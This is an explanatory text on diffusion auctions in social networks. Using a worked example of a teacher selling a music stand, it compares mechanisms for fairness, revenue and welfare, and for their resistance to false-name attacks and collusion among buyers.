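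Suppose Emil also knows Cleo. She can now hear of the sale from either Ben or Emil, so Ada is the only critical inviter. Under the information diffusion mechanism, Cleo would buy the stand for 8 dollars, Ada would receive 5, and the teacher would keep 3. Ben and Emil would get nothing, although Cleo can't hear of the sale unless one of them tells her.

The fair diffusion mechanism pays Ada only for what she could offer without Ben, Emil and Cleo. Here she gets nothing, because Dora's bid of 3 dollars would still be the highest. The mechanism shares the remaining 5 dollars among the teacher and those three buyers, as the Bailey-Cavallo refunds do. Each buyer's share is a third of what the amount would be without that buyer. This gives Emil 1.67 dollars and Ben 0.67, and takes 0.67 off Cleo's price. The teacher keeps 5 dollars instead of 3.

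The paper proves that the seller never earns less than under the information diffusion mechanism. Here, though, the wider rewards and the teacher's extra revenue both come at Ada's expense. She goes from 5 dollars to nothing, even though nobody else could have brought Ben, Emil or Cleo into the sale. The paper notes that the seller might not gain if spreading the news had a cost.

A more principled approach starts from the Shapley value, a standard way of dividing a group's gains. The members join one at a time, and each is credited with the amount she adds to the best possible welfare. Her Shapley value is her average credit over all possible orders of joining. In the teacher's network, counting the teacher as a member, the values are 4.28 for the teacher, 2.78 for Ada, 1.70 for Ben, 0.53 for Dora, 0.50 for Cleo and 0.20 for Emil. They add up to 10, which is what the stand is worth to Cleo.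 Everyone has a positive share, including Dora and Emil, who get nothing under the information diffusion mechanism.

Gu, Ge and colleagues, in *Fair Diffusion Auctions* (2026), call a rule fair to a degree $\epsilon$ if each honest buyer's expected gain is at least $\epsilon$ times her Shapley value and at most the full value. They show that earlier network auctions don't meet this standard for any positive $\epsilon$. In their *permutation diffusion auction*, which does meet it, the seller draws a random order of everyone, including herself, and goes through it. A buyer counts as connected once she can hear of the sale through people already drawn.

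- If the new buyer is connected and values the item more than any other connected buyer, she gets it and pays the highest value among those connected before her.
- Otherwise, she receives the amount by which her arrival raises the highest connected value.

The seller stops as soon as she sells the item and never goes back to a buyer she has passed. Suppose the order is the teacher, Cleo, Ben, Ada, Dora, Emil. Cleo and Ben aren't connected when the teacher reaches them. Ada's arrival connects them both, raising the highest value from 0 to 10, so the teacher pays Ada 10 dollars. Nobody later can beat Cleo's 10, and it is too late to sell to Cleo, so the teacher has paid out 10 dollars without selling the stand.

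So the seller can lose money. For $k$ identical items, Gu and colleagues guarantee each buyer at least $1/(k+1)$ of her Shapley value, which is half for a single item. This holds because, with at least that probability, nothing has been sold before the buyer's turn, in which case she gets full credit. The same calculation means that a single item stays unsold at least half the time. In the teacher's network, 387 of the 720 possible orders end without a sale. The teacher loses 1.09 dollars on average, and average welfare is 2.64, lower than if she had ignored the network.

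Gu and colleagues suggest that a seller who mainly wants publicity could treat the loss as an advertising cost. They explain that no truthful rule could pay everyone's full Shapley value and always avoid a deficit, since this would require efficiency. They leave open whether a seller can avoid a deficit while guaranteeing everyone some smaller fraction of that value.

### Giving the proceeds back

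Some organisers don't want to keep any of the money. *A Redistribution Framework for Diffusion Auctions* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a government disposing of confiscated property. Returning the money through Bailey-Cavallo refunds would discourage buyers from inviting others, because newcomers would get a share.

Their framework can start from any truthful network auction of a single item. It divides refunds using the tree that joins each buyer to her closest critical inviter. At each level, a buyer's branch gets a part of the money that depends on its size, and a chosen fraction $\alpha$ of what her invitations add goes to her. The rest goes to her dependents. With $\alpha$ at one half, the shares in the teacher's network are as follows:

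| | Ada | Dora | Ben | Emil | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the refund | 65% | 20% | 8.75% | 5% | 1.25% |

Ada would get only 50 percent if she told nobody, because she and Dora would split the refund equally. Gu, Zhang and their co-authors prove that nobody can increase her share of a fixed sum by hiding a neighbour. They state that their framework keeps the original auction truthful and individually rational and returns almost all of the revenue. For a second-price auction without a network, it gives the Bailey-Cavallo refunds. A seller who needs the money would not want this framework, but a group that shares an item could combine it with one of the truthful rules that never run a deficit.

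### The rules side by side

This table compares the rules on the original five-buyer network, assuming everyone bids honestly and passes on the news. The lottery and the two rules that use a reserve also assume values range from 0 to 10 dollars.

| Rule | Who gets the stand | Welfare | Teacher's balance | What the teacher gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network VCG | Cleo | 10 | −4 | Protection from a loss |
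| Second-price auction among contacts | Dora | 3 | 2 | Buyers she doesn't know |
| Information diffusion mechanism | Ben | 8 | 3 | Efficiency |
| Interruption VCG | Ben | 8 | 5 | Efficiency, and any gain from inviting |
| Participation VCG | Cleo | 10 | 5 | Protection from overbidding, and any gain from inviting |
| Groupwise-pivotal referral | Cleo | 10 | 3 | Protection from overbidding |
| Probabilistic diffusion mechanism | By lottery | 6.50 on average | 2.73 on average | Certainty; needs a known maximum value |
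| Information diffusion with a reserve of 5 | Ben | 8 | 5 | Efficiency; needs a known range of values |
| Auction set up for exactly five buyers | Cleo | 10 | 8 | Any sale at all if fewer than five come |
| Fair diffusion mechanism | Ben | 8 | 3 | Efficiency |
| Permutation diffusion auction | By lottery, often nobody | 2.64 on average | −1.09 on average | Efficiency, certainty and protection from a loss |

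## Testing a network sale for manipulation

The proofs behind these rules consider one buyer at a time, who may misstate her bid or hide some of her neighbours. They assume that she doesn't invite people who don't exist or make deals with other buyers. Online, a second account is easy to create, and people who invite one another can plan together. Before using a rule, a designer should therefore check what a buyer can gain from false identities and what a group can gain by cooperating.

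### False buyers in a chain

Buyers in a network sale can also gain by using false names, which researchers often call a *Sybil attack*. Nobody else knows the false buyers, so news of the sale can reach them only through the buyer who invented them, and they all count as her dependents.

Suppose Ada invents a friend called Abe, who bids nothing. She tells only Abe about the music stand, and Abe tells Ben and Emil. Under network VCG, Ada's reward is still 10 − 3 = 7 dollars. But the news must now pass through Abe too, and without him and his dependents the highest bid is again Dora's 3 dollars, so the teacher owes him another 7 dollars. Ada collects 14 dollars, and the teacher loses 11 instead of 4. With $m$ false buyers in the chain, the teacher loses $4+7m$ dollars, so her loss has no limit.

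Xiao and colleagues give an example in which the seller knows buyer a, who values the item at 10, and a knows buyer b, who values it at 100. If a is honest, she receives 100. If she places a false buyer who bids 20 between herself and b, she still receives 100, and the false buyer receives 100 − 10 = 90, because a's bid of 10 would be the highest left without him. Her total gain rises to 190, and the seller's loss rises from 90 to 170. If a also bid 0 in her own name, she would receive 200 in total, so false identities can also make it profitable to misstate a bid.

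The winner can use the same trick without knowing anyone. Cleo could bid 0 as herself and invent a friend who bids 10. The friend would win and pay 8, but Cleo would earn a reward of 10 − 8 = 2 as a critical inviter, so she would get the stand for 6 dollars. With three more false inviters, she would get it for nothing. Jeong likewise finds that under VCG, false bids can benefit the winner and hurt the seller.

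The cheaper VCG-RM payments for two stands have the same weakness. Abe would collect 6 dollars on top of Ada's 8.

### False buyers side by side

Under the information diffusion mechanism, a buyer gains nothing by adding a chain of false identities, because each buyer on the list pays what the one before her receives. If Ada places a false identity, Abe, between herself and her friends, and Abe bids nothing, the two identities together earn 2 dollars, the same as Ada earns alone.

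Ada can gain by inventing a false buyer beside the real ones. Suppose she tells Ben and Emil as before and also invents Abe, who bids 9 and invites nobody. Ada passes the stand on at the highest bid outside Ben's branch, which rises from Emil's 5 to Abe's 9, so she receives 9 − 3 = 6 dollars instead of 2. Ben would now have to pay 9 to keep the stand, so it goes to Cleo for 9. The teacher still keeps 9 − 6 = 3 dollars, and Ben loses the 3 dollars he would have gained.

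In an example by Xiao and colleagues, an inviter who would earn 10 by being honest earns 100 by inventing a neighbour who bids 100. The seller's revenue doesn't change, because it depends only on bids from outside the first critical inviter's branch, and the false buyer is inside it. Later buyers pay for the inviter's gain. In an example by Zhang and colleagues, a false bid raises the final buyer's price from 0.1 to 0.9, and the inviter receives the whole increase. The manipulation still matters to the seller, because buyers who expect to pay nearly their full value have little reason to answer an invitation.

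Ada runs a risk, because if Abe bids 11, he wins and she pays 3 dollars for a stand worth 2 to her. To avoid this, she needs some idea of the highest real bid.

This table shows how one false buyer, Abe, changes the outcomes of five rules on the teacher's network. Abe bids nothing under network VCG and 9 under the other four. He stands between Ada and her friends under network VCG and participation VCG, and beside Ben under the remaining three.

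| Rule | Ada's gain, honest | Ada's gain with Abe | Teacher's balance, honest | Teacher's balance with Abe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network VCG | 7 | 14 | −4 | −11 |
| Information diffusion mechanism | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Groupwise-pivotal referral | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Participation VCG | 0 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Interruption VCG | 0 | 0 | 5 | 9 |

Under interruption VCG, Abe's bid only moves the stand from Ben to Cleo, who pays the teacher 9 dollars for it.

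Zhang and colleagues class the groupwise-pivotal mechanism as false-name-proof. Jeong and Lee (2024), who designed it, also claim in *The groupwise-pivotal referral auction* that nobody gains from false bidders. But Ada could earn the same 6 dollars by bidding 9 herself, so these claims can only mean that using a false name gains a bidder no more than overbidding does. Jeong and Lee add that an inviter and the people she invited can't gain as a group by misreporting. Here, Ada's 4 extra dollars come from Ben and Cleo.

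Rules that depend on the number of people are especially easy to cheat. With two stands for sale under MUDAN, Dora could invent three friends, pass Ada as the buyer who has told the most people, and get a stand for free. In the auction set up for exactly five buyers, Ben could hide Cleo, invent a fifth buyer to replace her, and win at a price of 5. Refunds that grow with the size of a buyer's branch have the same problem. Chen and colleagues give an example in which one invented dependent raises a buyer's refund from 8.33 to 12.50.

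### Telling real buyers from invented ones

Chen and colleagues use the network to identify buyers who must be real. Every route to a false buyer passes through whoever invented that buyer. So a buyer must be real if there are routes to them from two people the seller already trusts, and those routes have nobody else in common. The seller starts by trusting her own contacts and anyone she can vouch for independently, such as a public figure. She then repeats the test until it adds nobody new. In the teacher's network, she can trust only Ada and Dora, since Ada could have invented the other three. If Dora also told Ben about the sale, he would pass.

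Excluding everyone who fails the test makes the sale untruthful. Suppose Ada and Dora both know Ben, and the teacher runs the information diffusion mechanism among the people who pass. If both women tell Ben about the sale, he buys the stand for 3 dollars. If Dora doesn't tell him, he looks like a buyer Ada invented, so the teacher excludes him and Dora gets the stand for 2 dollars.

The *Sybil tax mechanism* by Chen and colleagues keeps everyone in the sale but changes what inviters earn. Each buyer on the list still buys at the highest bid that remains when she and her dependents are removed. She sells at the highest bid among people she certainly didn't make up, and the seller keeps any gap between that price and what the next buyer pays. Ada would buy at 3 dollars. Because nobody she brought in is certain to be real, she would also sell at 3 and earn nothing. Ben would buy at 5 and keep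 the stand, and the teacher would collect all 5 dollars. If the teacher could vouch for Emil, Ada would sell at 5 and earn 2.

Without such outside information, no inviter earns anything, and the result is the same as under interruption VCG, apart from ties. Xiao and colleagues prove that interruption VCG is false-name-proof, because inventing dependents doesn't lower the winner's price and nobody else receives money. Their variant that pays the seller's only contact is not false-name-proof, because the contact can use a false bid to raise the price that the next buyer pays.

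Chen and colleagues designed the *Sybil cluster mechanism* to give people a reason to invite others. When a buyer who passes the test has heard of the sale by several equally short routes, the seller picks one at random and ignores the others. Suppose Dora, like Ada, knows Ben and Emil. The information diffusion mechanism would pay neither woman, because neither is essential. Under the cluster mechanism, Ada earns 2 dollars if the draw credits her with both men, and Dora earns 3 if they are both credited to her. If each woman is credited with one man, neither earns anything. The teacher keeps 3.75 dollars on average, compared with 5 under the information diffusion mechanism.

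The 2026 lottery by Zhang and colleagues is also false-name-proof if the seller lines up the buyers by distance, because false buyers always stand behind their inventor and don't affect her place. Let the first buyer in line have value $v$, let $f$ be the highest bid she makes under any name, and let $M$ be the highest bid in the line, on a scale where the known maximum is 1. If $f$ is below $M$, her expected gain before any charge from the seller is

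$$(1-M+f)\,v+\frac{M^2-f^2}{2}.$$

This has slope $v-f$, so she does best when $f=v$, which she can achieve by bidding honestly under her own name. The variant that favours buyers with more neighbours loses this protection, because buyers could invent neighbours. For several items, Zhang and colleagues keep possible false buyers in the same line as the person who may have invented them, which makes the mechanism false-name-proof but loses the guarantee on welfare.

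### What protection costs

Chen and colleagues prove that a false-name-proof, individually rational and no-deficit rule without a lottery can't guarantee any fixed share of the best possible welfare. Truthful no-deficit rules without lotteries already had this weakness, so protecting against false names doesn't introduce it.

They also prove that none of these rules is best in every sale. For any such rule and any fraction, however small, there is a sale in which the rule achieves less than that fraction of the welfare of another false-name-proof rule. The same is true of revenue. A seller therefore has to choose a rule based on the networks she expects to meet.

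The Sybil tax mechanism never earns the seller less than the information diffusion mechanism, but its welfare is never higher. Without outside information, it also gives Ada no reason to spend even ten cents on a message.

### Agreements between buyers

A rule is *collusion-proof* if no group of connected buyers can raise its combined gain by coordinating their reports. Only the combined gain matters, because members can pay one another. The buyers must be connected because they have to be able to talk to coordinate.

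Identity checks wouldn't stop Ada from manipulating the information diffusion mechanism. Instead of inventing Abe, she could ask Emil to bid 9 dollars. She would again receive 6 dollars instead of 2, and could give Emil half of the extra 4 dollars.

Interruption VCG prevents manipulation through false names, but Ada and Ben can still gain by colluding. If both are honest, Ben gains 3 dollars and Ada gains nothing. If Ada bids 8 dollars instead, she becomes the closest interruption agent, so she gets the stand for Dora's bid of 3 dollars and sells it to Ben for 4. Ada then gains 1 dollar, Ben gains 4, and the teacher receives 3 instead of 5.

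Zhang and Tang (2023), in *A Truthful Referral Auction Over Networks*, derive a limit on revenue from this. They argue that a seller can't count on more than the highest bid from outside the branch of the contact who leads to the winner. If she charges more, the people in that branch can bid as one buyer, pay the highest outside bid and share the difference. The teacher's limit is 3 dollars, which the information diffusion mechanism already collects. Interruption VCG and the Sybil tax mechanism each collect 2 dollars more, but only if Ada and Ben don't make a deal. The argument assumes that a group bidding as one pays only the highest outside bid, so a seller with a reserve price can still earn more.

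Extra routes protect the teacher from a deficit, but not from buyers who agree to keep quiet. Suppose Ada and Dora know each other and both know Ben. Neither can keep him out alone, and neither earns anything under the information diffusion mechanism. If Ada stays away and Dora tells nobody, Dora gets the stand for nothing and gains 3 dollars, which she can share with Ada. Zhang and colleagues use a similar example to show that the mechanism isn't collusion-proof.

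Changing what the first buyer in line pays the seller makes the lottery collusion-proof. The original charge counts bids from everyone who isn't her dependent, but the new one counts only bids from people who couldn't collude with her because every chain of acquaintances between them runs through the seller. The proof assumes that all members of a colluding group value the item equally, as they would if the winner always passed it to the member who wanted it most.

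In the teacher's original network, the change makes no difference, and she still earns 2.73 dollars on average. But if Dora also knows Ben, a chain of acquaintances links all five buyers, and the teacher earns nothing instead of the 5 dollars she would have earned under the original charge. In a well-connected social network, almost everyone belongs to one such group, so this protection could cost the seller nearly all her revenue.

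### Checking a rule by computer

Researchers showed that GIDM and DNA-MU can be manipulated, using networks of only seven and six buyers, respectively. A designer can look for such cases by programming the rule and trying every misreport on many small networks. If bids are whole dollars from 0 to 10, Ada has 11 possible bids and 4 choices of whom to invite, which makes 44 possible reports. The program can then test what happens when she adds a false buyer or colludes with another buyer. This search can find faults, but it can't prove that a rule has none.

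*Model checking* is a more systematic method, in which a program decides whether a logical statement is true of a given model. *Formal Verification of Diffusion Auctions* (Galimullin, Mittelmann and Perrussel, 2025) develops a logic for sales in which several sellers offer copies of the same item and pay buyers to invite their friends. A program can confirm each statement in the following example from the paper. A seller has a budget of 5, and the best bid among her contacts is 2, so her utility is 7. If she pays one contact 5 to invite his friends, a buyer who bids 9 joins and her utility rises to 9. One more invitation would reach an even higher bidder, but the seller has no money left to pay for it.

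It can also check whether the sellers' choices form an equilibrium. The difficulty depends on the question:

| Question | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Is a statement true after particular sellers pay particular buyers? | Polynomial time |
| Can all the sellers together reach a goal through some series of payments? | NP-complete |
| Can some sellers secure a result whatever the other sellers do? | PSPACE-complete |

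A program can answer the first question quickly if it can compute the winners and payments quickly. No known method is fast in every case for the other two, and the third may be harder than the second.

Galimullin and colleagues model only the sellers' strategies. A buyer in their model accepts the highest offer and invites all her friends. She can't bid falsely, hide a neighbour or invent one, so the logic can't yet detect any of the attacks above. The logic also checks one network at a time, whereas a proof of truthfulness has to cover every network.

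### Evidence from real people

Most of the evidence on network sales comes from simulations. Chen and colleagues generated networks of 100 buyers with random values, and found that both of their mechanisms came close to the best possible welfare on average, especially in dense networks. The Sybil tax mechanism earned the most revenue, while the cluster mechanism earned slightly less than the information diffusion mechanism. However, Chen and colleagues assumed everybody was honest, even under the rules that false names can defeat, so the simulations don't measure how much damage an attack would do. Zhang, Zheng and Zhao also used random values, on artificial small-world networks of 50 to 300 buyers.

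Companies have shown that rewards can make people spread the word. Zhang and Tang mention the file-storage company Dropbox, which used a referral programme to grow to more than 4 million users in under two years. But a Dropbox customer doesn't lose her storage when a friend signs up, and the DARPA balloon contest rewarded people for recruiting helpers, not rival bidders.

Two laboratory studies come closer to testing a network sale. In *Trading in Complex Networks* (2019), 144 volunteers in Madrid and Zaragoza traded through networks. *The Impact of Information Diffusion on Bidding Behavior in Secret Reserve* tested how information shared through social networks changes bids when the seller's reserve price is secret. Neither study paid people to invite competitors. No published experiment seems to have let people bid for an item and also earn a reward for bringing in someone who might outbid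 them.

In experiments on ordinary second-price auctions, bidders typically bid about a dollar more than their values, which offers some guidance for network sales. Rewards are differences between bids, so adding the same amount to every bid doesn't change them. If everyone in the teacher's network bid a dollar too much, she would be a dollar better off under both network VCG and the information diffusion mechanism. It is harder to predict whether Ben would tell Cleo about the stand, since he can't know his reward until the bids are in.
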